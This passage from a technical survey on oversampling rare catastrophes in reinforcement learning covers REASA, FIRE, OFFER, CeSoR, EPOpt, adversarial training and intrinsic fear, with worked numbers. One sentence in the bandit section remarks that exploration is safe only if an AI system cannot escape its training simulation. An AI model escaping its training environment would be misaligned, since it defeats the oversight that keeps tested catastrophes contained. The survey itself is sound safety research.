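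Frank and colleagues mention that a program could learn the true accident rate from data, but they expect this to be difficult in practice. Learning it would require counting accidents at their natural frequency, the slow process that oversampling is meant to avoid.

The engineer can, however, find out how much a wrong rate would matter. The simulated accidents and normal steps are equally valid whatever the true rate is, and only their weights have to change. In the example, the average results of −5,000 and 10 stay the same, which gives these values:

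| True accident probability | Contribution of accidents | Contribution of normal steps | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −2.5 | 9.995 | 7.5 |
| 0.001 | −5 | 9.99 | 4.99 |
| 0.002 | −10 | 9.98 | −0.02 |
| 0.003 | −15 | 9.97 | −5.03 |

The policy gains more than it loses only if the accident probability is below about 0.002, so the engineer needs only good evidence that the rate is below that threshold. By the rule of thumb from drug trials, about 1,500 real trials without an accident would be enough for 95% confidence. The calculation is harder over many steps because the value of the next state also depends on the accident rate. The program must then save its simulated steps and repeat the learning with new weights, but it doesn't have to rerun the simulation.

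Changing the weights cannot correct errors in how the simulator models accidents. If the simulated gusts are weaker than real ones, the average of −5,000 is wrong, and so is every row of the table.

### Accidents that the agent causes

In this model, the agent's current action affects neither the chance of an accident nor its immediate outcome. The model therefore excludes most accidents that a safety constraint is supposed to prevent, such as the collisions in Jam.

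An engineer could try to get around this by giving each state its own accident rate, but REASA needs the true rate for every state in advance. With separate rates, a robot could reduce its risk from gusts by walking through a valley instead of along an exposed ridge. The description of a state could even include the robot's last steering command. For collisions, though, the engineer would have to know how likely a crash is from each combination of position, speed and steering, which is what the agent is supposed to learn. The version of REASA for large problems has a single accident rate, so it cannot treat some states as riskier than others.

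REASA also estimates a single total, whereas a constrained problem requires a separate estimate of danger. An engineer could estimate the expected number of accidents by running REASA a second time, with a cost of 1 for each accident and 0 for everything else, and letting it find a separate accident rate for the simulator.

### From judging a policy to improving it

The 2008 paper only evaluates fixed policies. In his thesis, Frank also used REASA in a program that learned to build the network from nothing. He combined it with SARSA, a standard method that estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the one that looks best. On the ten-city network, the combination did no better than SARSA alone, though its results varied slightly less.

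The program first learned to build very large networks, then smaller ones as training continued. Because these networks had spare routes, a broken link rarely stopped any traffic. Failures therefore no longer met the third condition for a rare event, and making them more frequent taught the program very little. Frank concluded that the task was unsuitable for this kind of method. The combined program also designed a 26-node network that performed nearly 90% as well as one based on AT&T's own, but he did not run SARSA alone on this network, so the result does not show whether oversampling helped.

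*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied the same rate adjustment to a problem in which preparing for failures costs money. In edge computing, small servers near users run applications that need fast responses. As a user moves, a program decides whether to move the user's data to a closer server and whether to keep a backup on another server. If the server fails and there is no backup, the application stops working.

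*FIRE* uses Q-learning, which estimates Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[w(r + γ max_b Q(s′,b)) − Q(s,a)]

where max_b selects the best action b in the next state. The weight w and the rule for ε̂ are the same as in REASA. The program tracks the contributions of failures and normal steps for each state instead of each combination of state and action. With nine server locations, this means 360 states instead of 32,400 combinations.

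The model also differs usefully from that of Frank and colleagues in that the agent's actions affect how much harm a failure does, because it can place a backup beforehand. The agent still cannot influence whether a failure occurs. It cannot learn to avoid unreliable servers, because the probability of a failure is the same whichever server it chooses next.

Siew and colleagues proved that the table of Q values converges to the optimal one. As in the 2006 scheme, the weights cancel the altered odds at every step, so on average every update has the same target as in ordinary Q-learning. The proof does not extend to the version that replaces the table with a neural network.

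By the same reasoning, ordinary Q-learning also converges to the best policy at the natural failure rate, although Siew and colleagues write that it cannot. Oversampling can only make it converge faster or with less noise.

Their experiments simulated one user moving between three or nine locations, with a natural failure probability of 0.01 per time step. Delays between locations came from the ns-3 network simulator, and in the three-location case they chose the user's movement probabilities themselves. After training, they tested every policy with failures at the natural rate, so the final comparison did not rely on importance weights. This is practical because failures are fairly common, and about 10,000 time steps would be enough to estimate their frequency to within 10%.

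The program learned to keep a backup away from the main server. In one state, with a cost of 15,000 for an unprotected failure, it estimated a value of −15.1 for placing the backup on one of the other servers, −75.2 for having no backup, and −81.2 for placing it on the main server. The last choice is the worst because it adds the cost of a backup without providing protection.

Siew and colleagues compared *FIRE* with three versions of Q-learning. Two trained with failures at their natural rate, but only one of them could place backups. The third had neither backups nor failures in its training. *FIRE* had the lowest average cost and the lowest cost during failures, both with a table and with a neural network. Its storage costs were higher, and the neural-network version also had higher costs when nothing failed.

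Only the comparison with the first of the three programs is a fair test of oversampling, because the other two had no way to protect themselves. Even that comparison is doubtful. According to Siew and colleagues, the competing programs in the test with tables learned only "a uniform or random policy" and kept moving the data unnecessarily. One of them trained without any failures, so the rarity of failures cannot explain its result. The competitors may instead have had too little training or unsuitable settings. Also, at a failure probability of 0.01, ordinary Q-learning trains on about 1,000 failures in 100,000 simulated steps, so this is a mild test of a method for rare events.

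*FIRE* also lets users choose how much risk to accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.3, for example, the program takes 30% of its actions from the policy trained without failures and the rest from the one that prepares for them. Unlike c in a constrained problem, this setting is not a safety limit, so a user who wants at most one unprotected failure in 1,000 time steps cannot tell which number to choose without testing.

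A revised version of *FIRE* extends the model to many users who compete for the same servers and sometimes share the same data. It still depends on the engineer's figure for the failure rate, and in Q-learning a wrong figure can lead to both a wrong estimate and a wrong policy. If an unprotected failure costs 4,000 and has a probability of 0.01, the expected loss is 40 per time step, so a backup that costs 20 is worth having. If the true probability is 0.003, the expected loss is only 12, and the backup costs more than it saves. To find out how much this matters, the engineer has to repeat the learning for each plausible failure rate, because each may have a different best policy.

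## 2015–2022: adjusting the simulator while the policy changes

Which events are worth oversampling depends on what the agent can already do. Early in training, a robot hits obstacles that come straight at it, so a simulator that sends more of them produces useful crashes. Once the robot can dodge a single obstacle, most of its remaining crashes may happen when two close in from opposite sides. A proposal distribution tuned early in training then mostly generates situations the robot can already handle. The remaining crashes are rare in the simulator and have large importance weights, so the estimates become noisy again.

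This difficulty does not arise in the convergence proofs of 2006 and 2008 because they concern fixed policies. From 2015 on, several researchers looked for ways to adjust the simulated odds as the policy learns.

### Two updates after every run

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) optimises the policy and the simulator's settings together. The name is short for "off-environment reinforcement learning", because the agent learns about the natural environment from data from an altered one. The engineer chooses some *environment variables*, such as wind speed or friction, that nobody can control outside the simulator. One set of numbers, ψ, determines how the simulator draws these variables, and another, θ, determines the policy. After each run, the program changes θ to improve the policy and then changes ψ to make the next policy update less noisy.

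Ciosek and Whiteson wanted to avoid needing the list of accidents and the accident-rate setting that REASA, the 2008 algorithm, requires. An engineer may know that a helicopter becomes unstable in a tornado without knowing whether tornadoes matter for choosing between policies, which simulator settings produce a tornado, or how often the simulator should produce one.

OFFER improves the policy with a *policy gradient* method. The policy picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on θ, and the gradient is the direction in which to change θ so that the average reward rises fastest. Each run τ provides a noisy estimate of this direction:

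g(τ) = Σ γᵗ · ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · uₜ

The sum covers all steps t of the run, and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action taken. ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes this action more likely, and uₜ measures how much better or worse than expected the run went afterwards. Actions that preceded good results therefore become more likely.

Since ψ has altered the odds, the program multiplies g(τ) by the importance weight p(τ)/f(τ), where f is the proposal distribution that ψ produces.

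The program then adjusts ψ to reduce the variance of this weighted gradient, added up over all the components of θ. The only part of the variance that depends on ψ is

Σ p(τ)² |g(τ)|² / f(τ)

where the sum covers all possible runs. It is smallest when f(τ) is proportional to p(τ)|g(τ)|. This is the earlier formula for the ideal proposal, with the size of the gradient in place of the cost.

Suppose a storm occurs in 1% of natural runs and the gradient is typically 1,000 times larger in a storm. The best storm rate for the simulator is then 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 91%. If the agent learns to cope and the gradient in storms is only 100 times larger, the best rate falls to about 50%. If storms and calm weather produce gradients of the same size, the best rate is the natural 1%, so a simulator that follows this rule no longer oversamples storms.

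The rule can also waste runs on unpredictable accidents that no action could have prevented. These accidents may get a high rate because their penalties make the gradient noisy, even though the agent has nothing to learn from them.

OFFER can discover only rare events that its simulator already produces occasionally. If the simulator starts at the natural odds, the first runs are probably all normal. Normal runs are then the only source of variance in the data, so each update makes them slightly more likely and storms slightly less likely. At a natural rate of 1%, the first storm occurs after about 100 runs and moves the odds back. If an event occurs only once in a million runs, the program could spend most of its training making that event less likely. Starting from odds that already favour dangerous events avoids this, as it did for the cross-entropy method on queues, but the engineer then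 needs some idea of what those events are.

### Why one learning rate is not enough

An ordinary policy gradient method uses the same learning rate for every parameter, which works badly when rare and normal events have very different penalties and affect different parts of the policy. In the storm example, a parameter that matters only in storms has an average gradient of about 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while one that matters only in calm weather averages about 0.99. The importance weights preserve the ratio between them because it is a property of the natural environment. A learning rate low enough to keep the storm parameter stable makes the calm-weather parameter learn about ten times too slowly.

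Ciosek and Whiteson's 2016 workshop version, *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, calls separate learning rates "essential, not merely desirable" in this setting. OFFER obtains them with a form of Newton's method. It estimates how sharply the average reward curves along each component of θ and divides that component of the gradient by the curvature. Multiplying the penalties in storms by 1,000 multiplies both the gradient and the curvature by 1,000, so the size of the step stays the same. OFFER ignores interactions between components, so the calculation takes about as much compute as ordinary gradient ascent.

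Ciosek and Whiteson update ψ with ADAM, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They do not use it for the policy because its steps are not proportional to the gradient estimate, so reducing the variance of the estimate would not necessarily reduce the variance of the steps.

### What a poor proposal does to learning

Ciosek and Whiteson prove that θ converges to a locally optimal policy and ψ to a locally optimal setting of the simulator. The proof has nine assumptions, of which these matter most in practice:

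- The simulator gives every possible run a probability above zero.
- Every policy during training lies in a region around the optimum where the objective has the shape of a bowl.
- The estimated curvatures always have the right sign.
- Learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.
- Very large gradient estimates are rare enough for the variance, and a slightly higher moment, to stay bounded.

The assumption about the bowl is strong because it requires training to start near a good policy and stay near it. The proof therefore applies to the end of training and doesn't guarantee that an untrained policy will get that far.

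Ciosek and Whiteson note that the result holds for any simulator settings, and that a poor choice of ψ "will only slow convergence, not prevent it". As in the 2006 scheme, the weights correct for the altered odds even as those odds change, so a poor ψ makes the gradient estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. But the assumption about large gradient estimates excludes choices of ψ that make the variance infinite.

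### A hill that sometimes moves

In the standard mountain car task, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Ciosek and Whiteson added an event that occurs in 1% of episodes. It shifts the landscape to the right, which changes when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and it multiplies all penalties by 1,000. If a car drove equally well in both landscapes, about 91% of its average penalty would come from the 1% of episodes with the event.

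The experiments compared OFFER with the same policy update trained with rare events at their natural frequency, averaging results over 48 runs. They measured the average penalty in the original task, so the comparison does not depend on the importance weights.

In the first version, the car could tell which landscape it was in and had separate features for each. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80% and greatly reduced the average penalty, while the baseline barely reduced it. The baseline did learn to drive in normal episodes, which made up 99% of its data but contributed little to the average penalty. OFFER learned more slowly in normal episodes because it saw only a fifth as many.

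In the second version, both landscapes shared the same features, so the car could not tell them apart and needed one policy that balanced the two. OFFER made about 90% of episodes rare. It again did much better than the baseline overall. In normal episodes it started more slowly but soon caught up, because the landscapes are similar enough that practice in one helps in the other. Both learned rates are close to the 91% in the storm example, where the gradient was also 1,000 times larger in the rare case.

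In a third version, the rare event happened only when two triggers occurred together. Two other variables made the road slippery or the controls jittery, with much smaller effects. OFFER learned to make both triggers likely, while the rates for slippery and jittery conditions varied from run to run.

The last task used a simulated robot arm with three joints. Supratik Paul and colleagues had proposed the task in 2016 as a test for rare events. The arm had to reach a target and incurred a large penalty for hitting a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close. OFFER learned to avoid the wall even when it was close, while the baseline failed to solve the task.

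Ciosek and Whiteson show the differences in penalty as learning curves but give no table of final scores. The curves for mountain car need a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10 million. The advantage is clearly large, but the paper does not quantify it.

The experiments also avoid the worst problem with importance weights. In the first two versions of mountain car, the simulator draws the altered variable once per episode. When 80% of episodes are rare, a rare episode has a weight of 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 and a normal episode has a weight of 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, however long the episode lasts. Even with four variables, the weight has only four factors. If the simulator altered the wind at every step, the weight would gain a factor at each step and could become extreme, as in the earlier example with gusts. OFFER does not prevent this.

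### Learning from the worst outcomes

OFFER maximises average reward, so a catastrophe counts only as much as it lowers the average. An engineer who wants a policy that holds up when things go badly can use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR(R) = E[R | R ≤ q]

Here R is the total reward of a run, and q is the threshold that a fraction α of runs score below. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 runs, CVaR is the average reward of the worst 50.

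*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes 32 points on average, though the amount varies widely. The average loss from crossing is therefore 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose by taking the extra steps on a longer, unguarded path. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the guard takes about 76 points on average. The short path therefore has a better average return but a worse CVaR than the long path.

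In 2015, Aviv Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Shie Mannor published a policy gradient method for CVaR. It simulates a batch of runs, keeps the worst fraction α and updates the policy from those alone. With a batch of 400, it learns from 20 runs at α = 0.05 and from 4 at α = 0.01. It has to discard the rest because small changes to the good outcomes do not affect the average of the worst ones.

If the simulator could produce only runs from the worst share, the program could use them all, each with a weight of α. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this would reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level. The proof assumes that the program has the exact threshold q. The gain is smaller in practice because the simulator can only approximate such a distribution.

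Sampling more bad runs is not always enough, however. Each run in the worst share affects the update in proportion to R − q, the distance of its total R below the threshold q. If all of the worst runs have the same total, this distance is zero and learning stops. In the maze, the 2015 method soon learned to avoid the guard, and up to half of its training episodes reached the goal by the long path. The program never learned from these episodes because none was among the worst 5%. The worst episodes, in which the agent neither met the guard nor reached the goal, all scored −32, so their distance from the threshold was zero.

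Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and prove that larger batches make it worse. If a share β > α of runs has the same lowest score, the probability of escaping it within n updates, with batches of N runs, is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²). For α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

### Bad conditions instead of bad results

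A run can go badly because of the conditions or because of the agent's own choices. Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), makes bad conditions more common but at first lets the agent learn from good and bad results alike. For each batch of 400 episodes, the program usually takes these steps:

1. It draws 80 episodes under natural conditions and 320 from the current proposal distribution.
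2. It gives each natural episode a weight of 1 and each of the others the importance weight of its conditions.
3. It uses the cross-entropy method to move the simulator towards the conditions in the worst episodes.
4. It updates the policy from the worst share α′ of outcomes. This share starts at 100% and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training.

The 80 natural episodes help the program find new weaknesses in the policy, which it might miss if the simulator produced only conditions that used to be dangerous. In the maze, the simulator adapted as the policy changed. It first made the guard appear more often and carry a larger penalty, then drifted back to the natural settings after the agent had switched to the long path, where the guard no longer made any difference.

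Greenberg and colleagues tested the trained agents in separate episodes. The table gives the maze results, including those for two versions of QR-DQN, a method that learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average.

| Method | Average score | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, maximising the average | 3 | −73 |
| 2015 CVaR method | −32 | −32 |
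| QR-DQN, trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR lowered the average score by two points but improved the CVaR by 56. It needed both the altered simulator and the gradual change in α′. With the altered simulator alone, the agent could not learn from its successes, as with the 2015 method, so oversampling danger did not help in this maze. With the gradual change alone, it learned the short path, and by the time α′ was low enough to discourage this, it no longer tried the long one.

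In the second task, a car follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds, staying as close as possible without colliding. The leader chooses one of five actions every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with a probability of 0.002, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency brake. At α = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a greater distance from the leader and used the accelerator and brake less often. CeSoR had no accidents in testing, while the ordinary policy gradient method had rare ones. The 2015 method did worse than the ordinary one even on CVaR, which it was designed to improve.

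In the third task, a program rents servers to handle requests from users, and a sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 one-hour episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the ordinary method's and 17% lower than the 2015 method's. Its average cost was 7% higher than the ordinary method's and 33% lower than the 2015 method's. CeSoR normally kept five servers and added more during a peak, while the 2015 method paid for eight at all times.

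The server task was hard for the sampler because it could make peaks more frequent but could not set their number to exactly one per episode. Raising the rate enough to make one peak likely also produced episodes with several. The weights correct for this because the natural probability of each number of peaks is known, but the program still uses simulation time on episodes that almost never happen naturally.

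In the driving task, the weights are less reliable. The simulator draws 20 actions for the leader, so each episode's weight is a product of 20 factors. Greenberg and colleagues keep the calculation stable by raising any weight below 0.2 to 0.2 and lowering any above 5 to 5. Suppose the simulator raises the probability of an emergency brake from 0.002 to 0.05 and leaves the proportions of the other actions unchanged. An episode with one emergency brake should have a weight of about 0.10, and one with two about 0.004. Both are raised to 0.2, which is about twice the correct weight for the first and about 50 times the correct weight for the second.

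The policy therefore trains as though repeated emergency braking were much more common than it is, which probably makes it more cautious. Greenberg and colleagues prove that CeSoR converges, but the proof uses the exact weights. The test scores do not depend on the weights, so they are still a fair measure of the final policy.

The threshold for the worst 1% is also uncertain, since the program estimates it from the 80 natural episodes alone. By the paper's definition, the estimate is the score of the worst of the 80. There is a 45% chance that none of them belongs to the true worst 1%, in which case the program sets the threshold too high. The program still needs natural episodes even with oversampling, because it can't estimate where the worst 1% begins without them.

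CVaR is computed from the total reward, so either a slow journey or a collision can put a run among the worst. As with REASA, checking a safety limit therefore requires a separate estimate of danger.

Greenberg and colleagues point out that the method does not always require a simulator. A company that collects driving data on real roads could send its cars out more often at risky hours and weight the data to correct for the change. The cars would then encounter real danger more often, so this approach suits only dangers that a trained driver can handle.

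### Trying catastrophes for free

Limiting the weights makes the estimates wrong, but in some problems this does not affect the final choice. The forum post *Online Learning 2* describes such a case, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It concerns a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and observes the results. The learner may try catastrophic arms during an exploration phase, because the catastrophes are simulated or human overseers only evaluate the proposed actions. It must then commit to one arm for real use.

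For a situation x, arm i earns a reward R(x,i) between 0 and b and has a catastrophic risk C(x,i) between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

M(x,i) = R(x,i) − C(x,i)/τ

where τ is the *risk tolerance*, a very small number. With τ = 10⁻⁶, a certain catastrophe costs a million units of reward. An arm that earns 0.9 with a catastrophe probability of one in ten million has an average payoff of 0.8, so it is better than a perfectly safe arm that earns 0.7. At a probability of one in a million, its payoff falls to −0.1 and the safe arm is better.

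Natural situations follow a known distribution p. For each arm i, the post defines a *risk distribution* qᵢ, the distribution of situations given that the arm has caused a catastrophe. The learner has only a guess q̂ᵢ of qᵢ, but the guess contains "a grain of truth", meaning that q̂ᵢ(x) is at least qᵢ(x)/a for every situation x, where a is a known constant. If a = 10 and half of an arm's catastrophes happen on icy bends, the guess must give icy bends a probability of at least 5%.

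To evaluate an arm, the learner draws one situation x from p to observe the reward and another, x′, from q̂ᵢ to observe the risk. It then calculates a substitute payoff:

S = R(x,i) − min{a(b + ε), p(x′)C(x′,i) / [τ q̂ᵢ(x′)]}

The fraction is the risk penalty, corrected by the importance weight p/q̂ᵢ. The learner limits it to a(b + ε), where ε is the allowed loss of payoff compared with the best arm.

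This limit does no harm because of the grain of truth, which ensures that no weighted penalty exceeds *a* times the arm's true average penalty. If the true average is below *b* + ε, the limit never applies and the estimate is correct on average. If the true average is higher, the limit may make the arm look much safer than it is, but the average substitute penalty is still at least *b* + ε. Since rewards never exceed *b*, the arm's estimated payoff is then −ε or lower. The post assumes that at least one arm carries no risk, and this arm has a payoff of at least zero, so the learner still rejects the dangerous one.

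The benefit is a much narrower range of possible payoffs. With K arms and an accepted failure probability of δ, the number of trials for a standard algorithm at natural odds is proportional to

K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²

The substitute payoff replaces 1/τ with a(b + ε). For b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 10 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the squared term falls from about a trillion to 144. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the formulas give worst-case guarantees and a simpler check at natural odds needs a number of trials proportional to 1/τ, not 1/τ².

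Among other corrections, comments on the post pointed out that its first version defined the risk distribution using the reward R instead of the risk C. A commenter also asked why the number of trials grows with a², when repeatedly testing an arm on situations from q̂ᵢ would require a number proportional to a. According to the reply, the square is almost certainly unnecessary, and the main point was to replace the dependence on 1/τ with a dependence on a. The learner could just sample from q̂ᵢ if the goal were to rule out catastrophes altogether. The added complexity is for striking a particular balance between reward and risk.

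The same commenter suggested calling the approach "adversarial training" and keeping "red team" for the people or AI system searching for dangerous inputs. The post had used "red teaming" for the whole procedure.

The grain of truth is the hardest condition to meet, as the post acknowledges. The guess must give a nonzero probability to every kind of situation in which any arm could cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, the learner never tests the situations the guess leaves out and may choose an arm that fails in one of them. The learner also has to know how often each situation occurs naturally. Catastrophes during exploration are harmless only if their effects stay within that phase, which would no longer hold if an AI system could escape from its training simulation.

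A follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, drops the fixed distribution of situations and the separate exploration phase. An adversary may choose each new situation, and the learner sets the probability of pausing to check at each step. When it checks, it sees the reward and risk of its chosen arm but earns nothing; otherwise, the arm takes effect and the learner sees no result. Over T steps, both the number of checks and the total loss compared with the best arm grow in proportion to T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. The learner needs advance estimates of how often to check that are never too low and not too high overall. It also needs an arm that is always safe, such as standing still, which a self-driving car does not have, according to the post.

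Later theory covers cases with no free trials. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) lets the learner ask a mentor a limited number of questions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) also removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act, for a reward of zero, whenever acting could do irreparable damage.

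## From 2016: training on extra danger without correcting for it

Calculating importance weights requires the probability of each event outside the simulator, which engineers often don't know. For example, nobody knows how often a delivery robot will meet a wet floor in buildings it hasn't entered. Even when these probabilities are known, the weights can add more noise than oversampling removes. From 2016 on, several research groups left the weights out.

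Some researchers also did not want the policy that is best on average. A policy that does slightly worse in most conditions but still works in the worst ones may be better, especially if the simulator models bad conditions only roughly.

### What the agent then learns to maximise

Let x stand for the conditions of a run, such as wind and friction, and let V(x,θ) be the average reward of policy θ under those conditions. The value of the policy under natural conditions is

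J_p(θ) = Σ p(x) V(x,θ)

If the simulator draws conditions from a proposal distribution q and the program applies no weights, training maximises

J_q(θ) = Σ q(x) V(x,θ)

This is the policy's value in a more dangerous world, where bad conditions are as common as they are in the simulator. Longer training brings the policy closer to the best one for that world, which may not be the best one for the real world.

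Suppose a robot can cross a hill by an exposed ridge or a sheltered valley. The ridge earns 10 points more, but a gust there loses 1,000. If a gust hits one ridge crossing in a thousand, the ridge is worth 9 points more than the valley on average. If the simulator raises the probability to 0.1, the ridge is worth 90 points less. An agent trained without correcting for the increase takes the valley and gives up an average of 9 points per crossing. The engineer may accept that loss because the valley is the better choice if the true probability is above 0.01.

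The loss disappears if the robot can measure the wind before it chooses. It then takes the ridge in calm air and the valley in wind, which is the best policy however often the wind blows. The choice of q affects only how quickly the robot learns each half of this policy. If danger comes without warning, or the policy is too simple to treat the two cases differently, the robot must take the same route in both, and q determines which route it learns.

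*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, uses the same notation to describe current training methods. Some developers replay recorded traffic, some arrange scenes by difficulty, and some use *adversarial training*, which adds scenes designed to make the policy fail. According to the paper, these approaches differ mainly in how they construct q.

### EPOpt: learning from the worst tenth

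*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) aims to train policies that still work on a robot whose weight or friction differs from the simulator's. One test case was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. When trained with a single torso mass, it fell over at even slightly different masses.

EPOpt gives the hopper a different body in every run. The torso mass averages 6 and ranges from 3 to 9, and ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia vary too. For each update, the program

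1. draws 240 sets of these values from a distribution that expresses the engineer's beliefs about the real robot;
2. simulates one run with each set;
3. finds the score that a share α of the runs fall below;
4. updates the policy from those runs and discards the rest.

At α = 0.1, the policy learns from only the 24 worst runs, so the objective is the conditional value at risk, as in the 2015 method described earlier. Discarding the other 216 runs has the same effect as using a simulator that produces only the worst tenth, ten times as often. The conditions that produce the worst runs change as the policy learns. Once the hopper can handle a heavy torso, for example, slippery floors may make up most of the worst tenth. A run can also fall in the worst tenth because of an unlucky start, since the program tries each body only once.

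Starting with a small α made learning unstable, because the agent mostly learned which behaviour to avoid and rarely found any that worked. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the runs for the first 100 updates and on only the worst share for the next 100. They tested the policies on a grid of different bodies.

| Training | Mean score | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
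| One average body | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied bodies, all runs | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied bodies, worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied bodies, worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the robot's body nearly doubled the mean score. Learning from only the worst tenth lowered the mean by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Narrowing this to the worst twentieth lowered the mean by another 6% and raised the 5th percentile by only 44 points. A grid contains more extreme bodies than the engineer's distribution would produce, so these averages do not measure how much a typical robot would lose.

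Real data can improve the engineer's beliefs. After each run in the target environment, EPOpt compares the recorded movements with those that different bodies would have produced, and shifts its distribution towards the bodies that fit. In one test, the true mass and friction were far from the initial guess. Five runs were enough to find a policy that let the robot hop without falling, whereas learning from scratch there would have taken more than 20,000. The target was itself a simulation. Five runs can reveal a lot about the robot's mass because mass affects every step, but they would reveal almost nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand runs.

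### An opponent that applies forces

To use EPOpt, an engineer has to list what might vary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by treating every difference between simulator and reality as an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, acts like a push against the foot. A second agent, the adversary, learns which forces do the most harm. Whenever the robot receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r, so the aim of training is

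max over μ, min over ν, of E[Σ r(s, a¹, a²)]

where μ is the robot's policy, ν is the adversary's, and a¹ and a² are their actions. The program trains the robot for a number of updates while the adversary stays fixed, then trains the adversary against the fixed robot, and repeats. With an adversary that never changed, the robot could learn to cope with its particular habits and nothing else.

The adversary learned forces that made physical sense. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, it pushed a tilted pole further over. If the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

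The limit on the adversary's strength plays the same role as α in EPOpt. A stronger adversary concentrates training on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. In the extreme case, the robot fails whatever it does and so has nothing to learn from.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without one. In tests with no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 7% higher on a running robot and 8% higher on a two-legged walker. It scored about 1% lower on a swimmer and the hopper, and the same on the pole. Adversarial training also produced better scores when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

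Ordinary performance therefore dropped very little, but these tasks may suit the method unusually well. A gait that withstands pushes is probably a good gait anyway, and none of the tasks requires a choice like the one between ridge and valley.

The adversary's forces also have no natural probability, so an engineer cannot calculate importance weights to convert the rate of falls under attack into a rate for normal use. With EPOpt, the engineer can at least test the finished policy on bodies drawn from the original distribution.

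### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) oversampled danger for a different reason. It studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q values with a neural network trained on a store of past experience. As catastrophes become rarer, the network's estimates of how bad they are get worse, and the policy drifts back towards them. A larger penalty does not help, because it disappears from the training data along with the catastrophe.

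They demonstrated this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right in small, slightly random steps and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The solution is to turn back above a certain height. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with more training it degraded to always moving right, which sent the player over the edge.

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network F that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. When a catastrophe occurs, the program puts the states just before it in a danger store and the earlier states of that run in a safe store. Every training batch for F takes half its states from each store, however rare danger has been. The agent then learns Q values from the target

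y = r + max_b Q(s′,b) − λF(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty for entering a state that F rates as dangerous.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often to the Q-network itself. They report, without giving figures, that this did no better than an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the agent needs the idea of a danger zone around the catastrophe.

The penalty could make the agent too timid, so the paper proves a limit on how much reward would be lost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and that the best policy without the penalty is in the danger zone with a probability of at most ε. The best policy with the penalty then earns at most λε less reward per step. This is because the penalty would lower the first policy's score by at most λε, and the second policy scores at least as well as that even after subtracting its own penalties.

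With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss once ε reaches 0.025, because λε is then 1, the largest possible loss.

With intrinsic fear, every agent in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. In the pole-balancing task, when the danger zone was too small, some agents received a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the zone to 20 moves.

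They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored more and died less often than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the fearful agent learned quickly. The penalty gave it useful feedback before it first reached the other side, so this result is more about learning speed than forgetting. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored more but died about as often. A fear penalty, like the 50-point collision penalty in Jam, still allows the agent to accept deaths in exchange for points.

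### How balanced batches exaggerate danger

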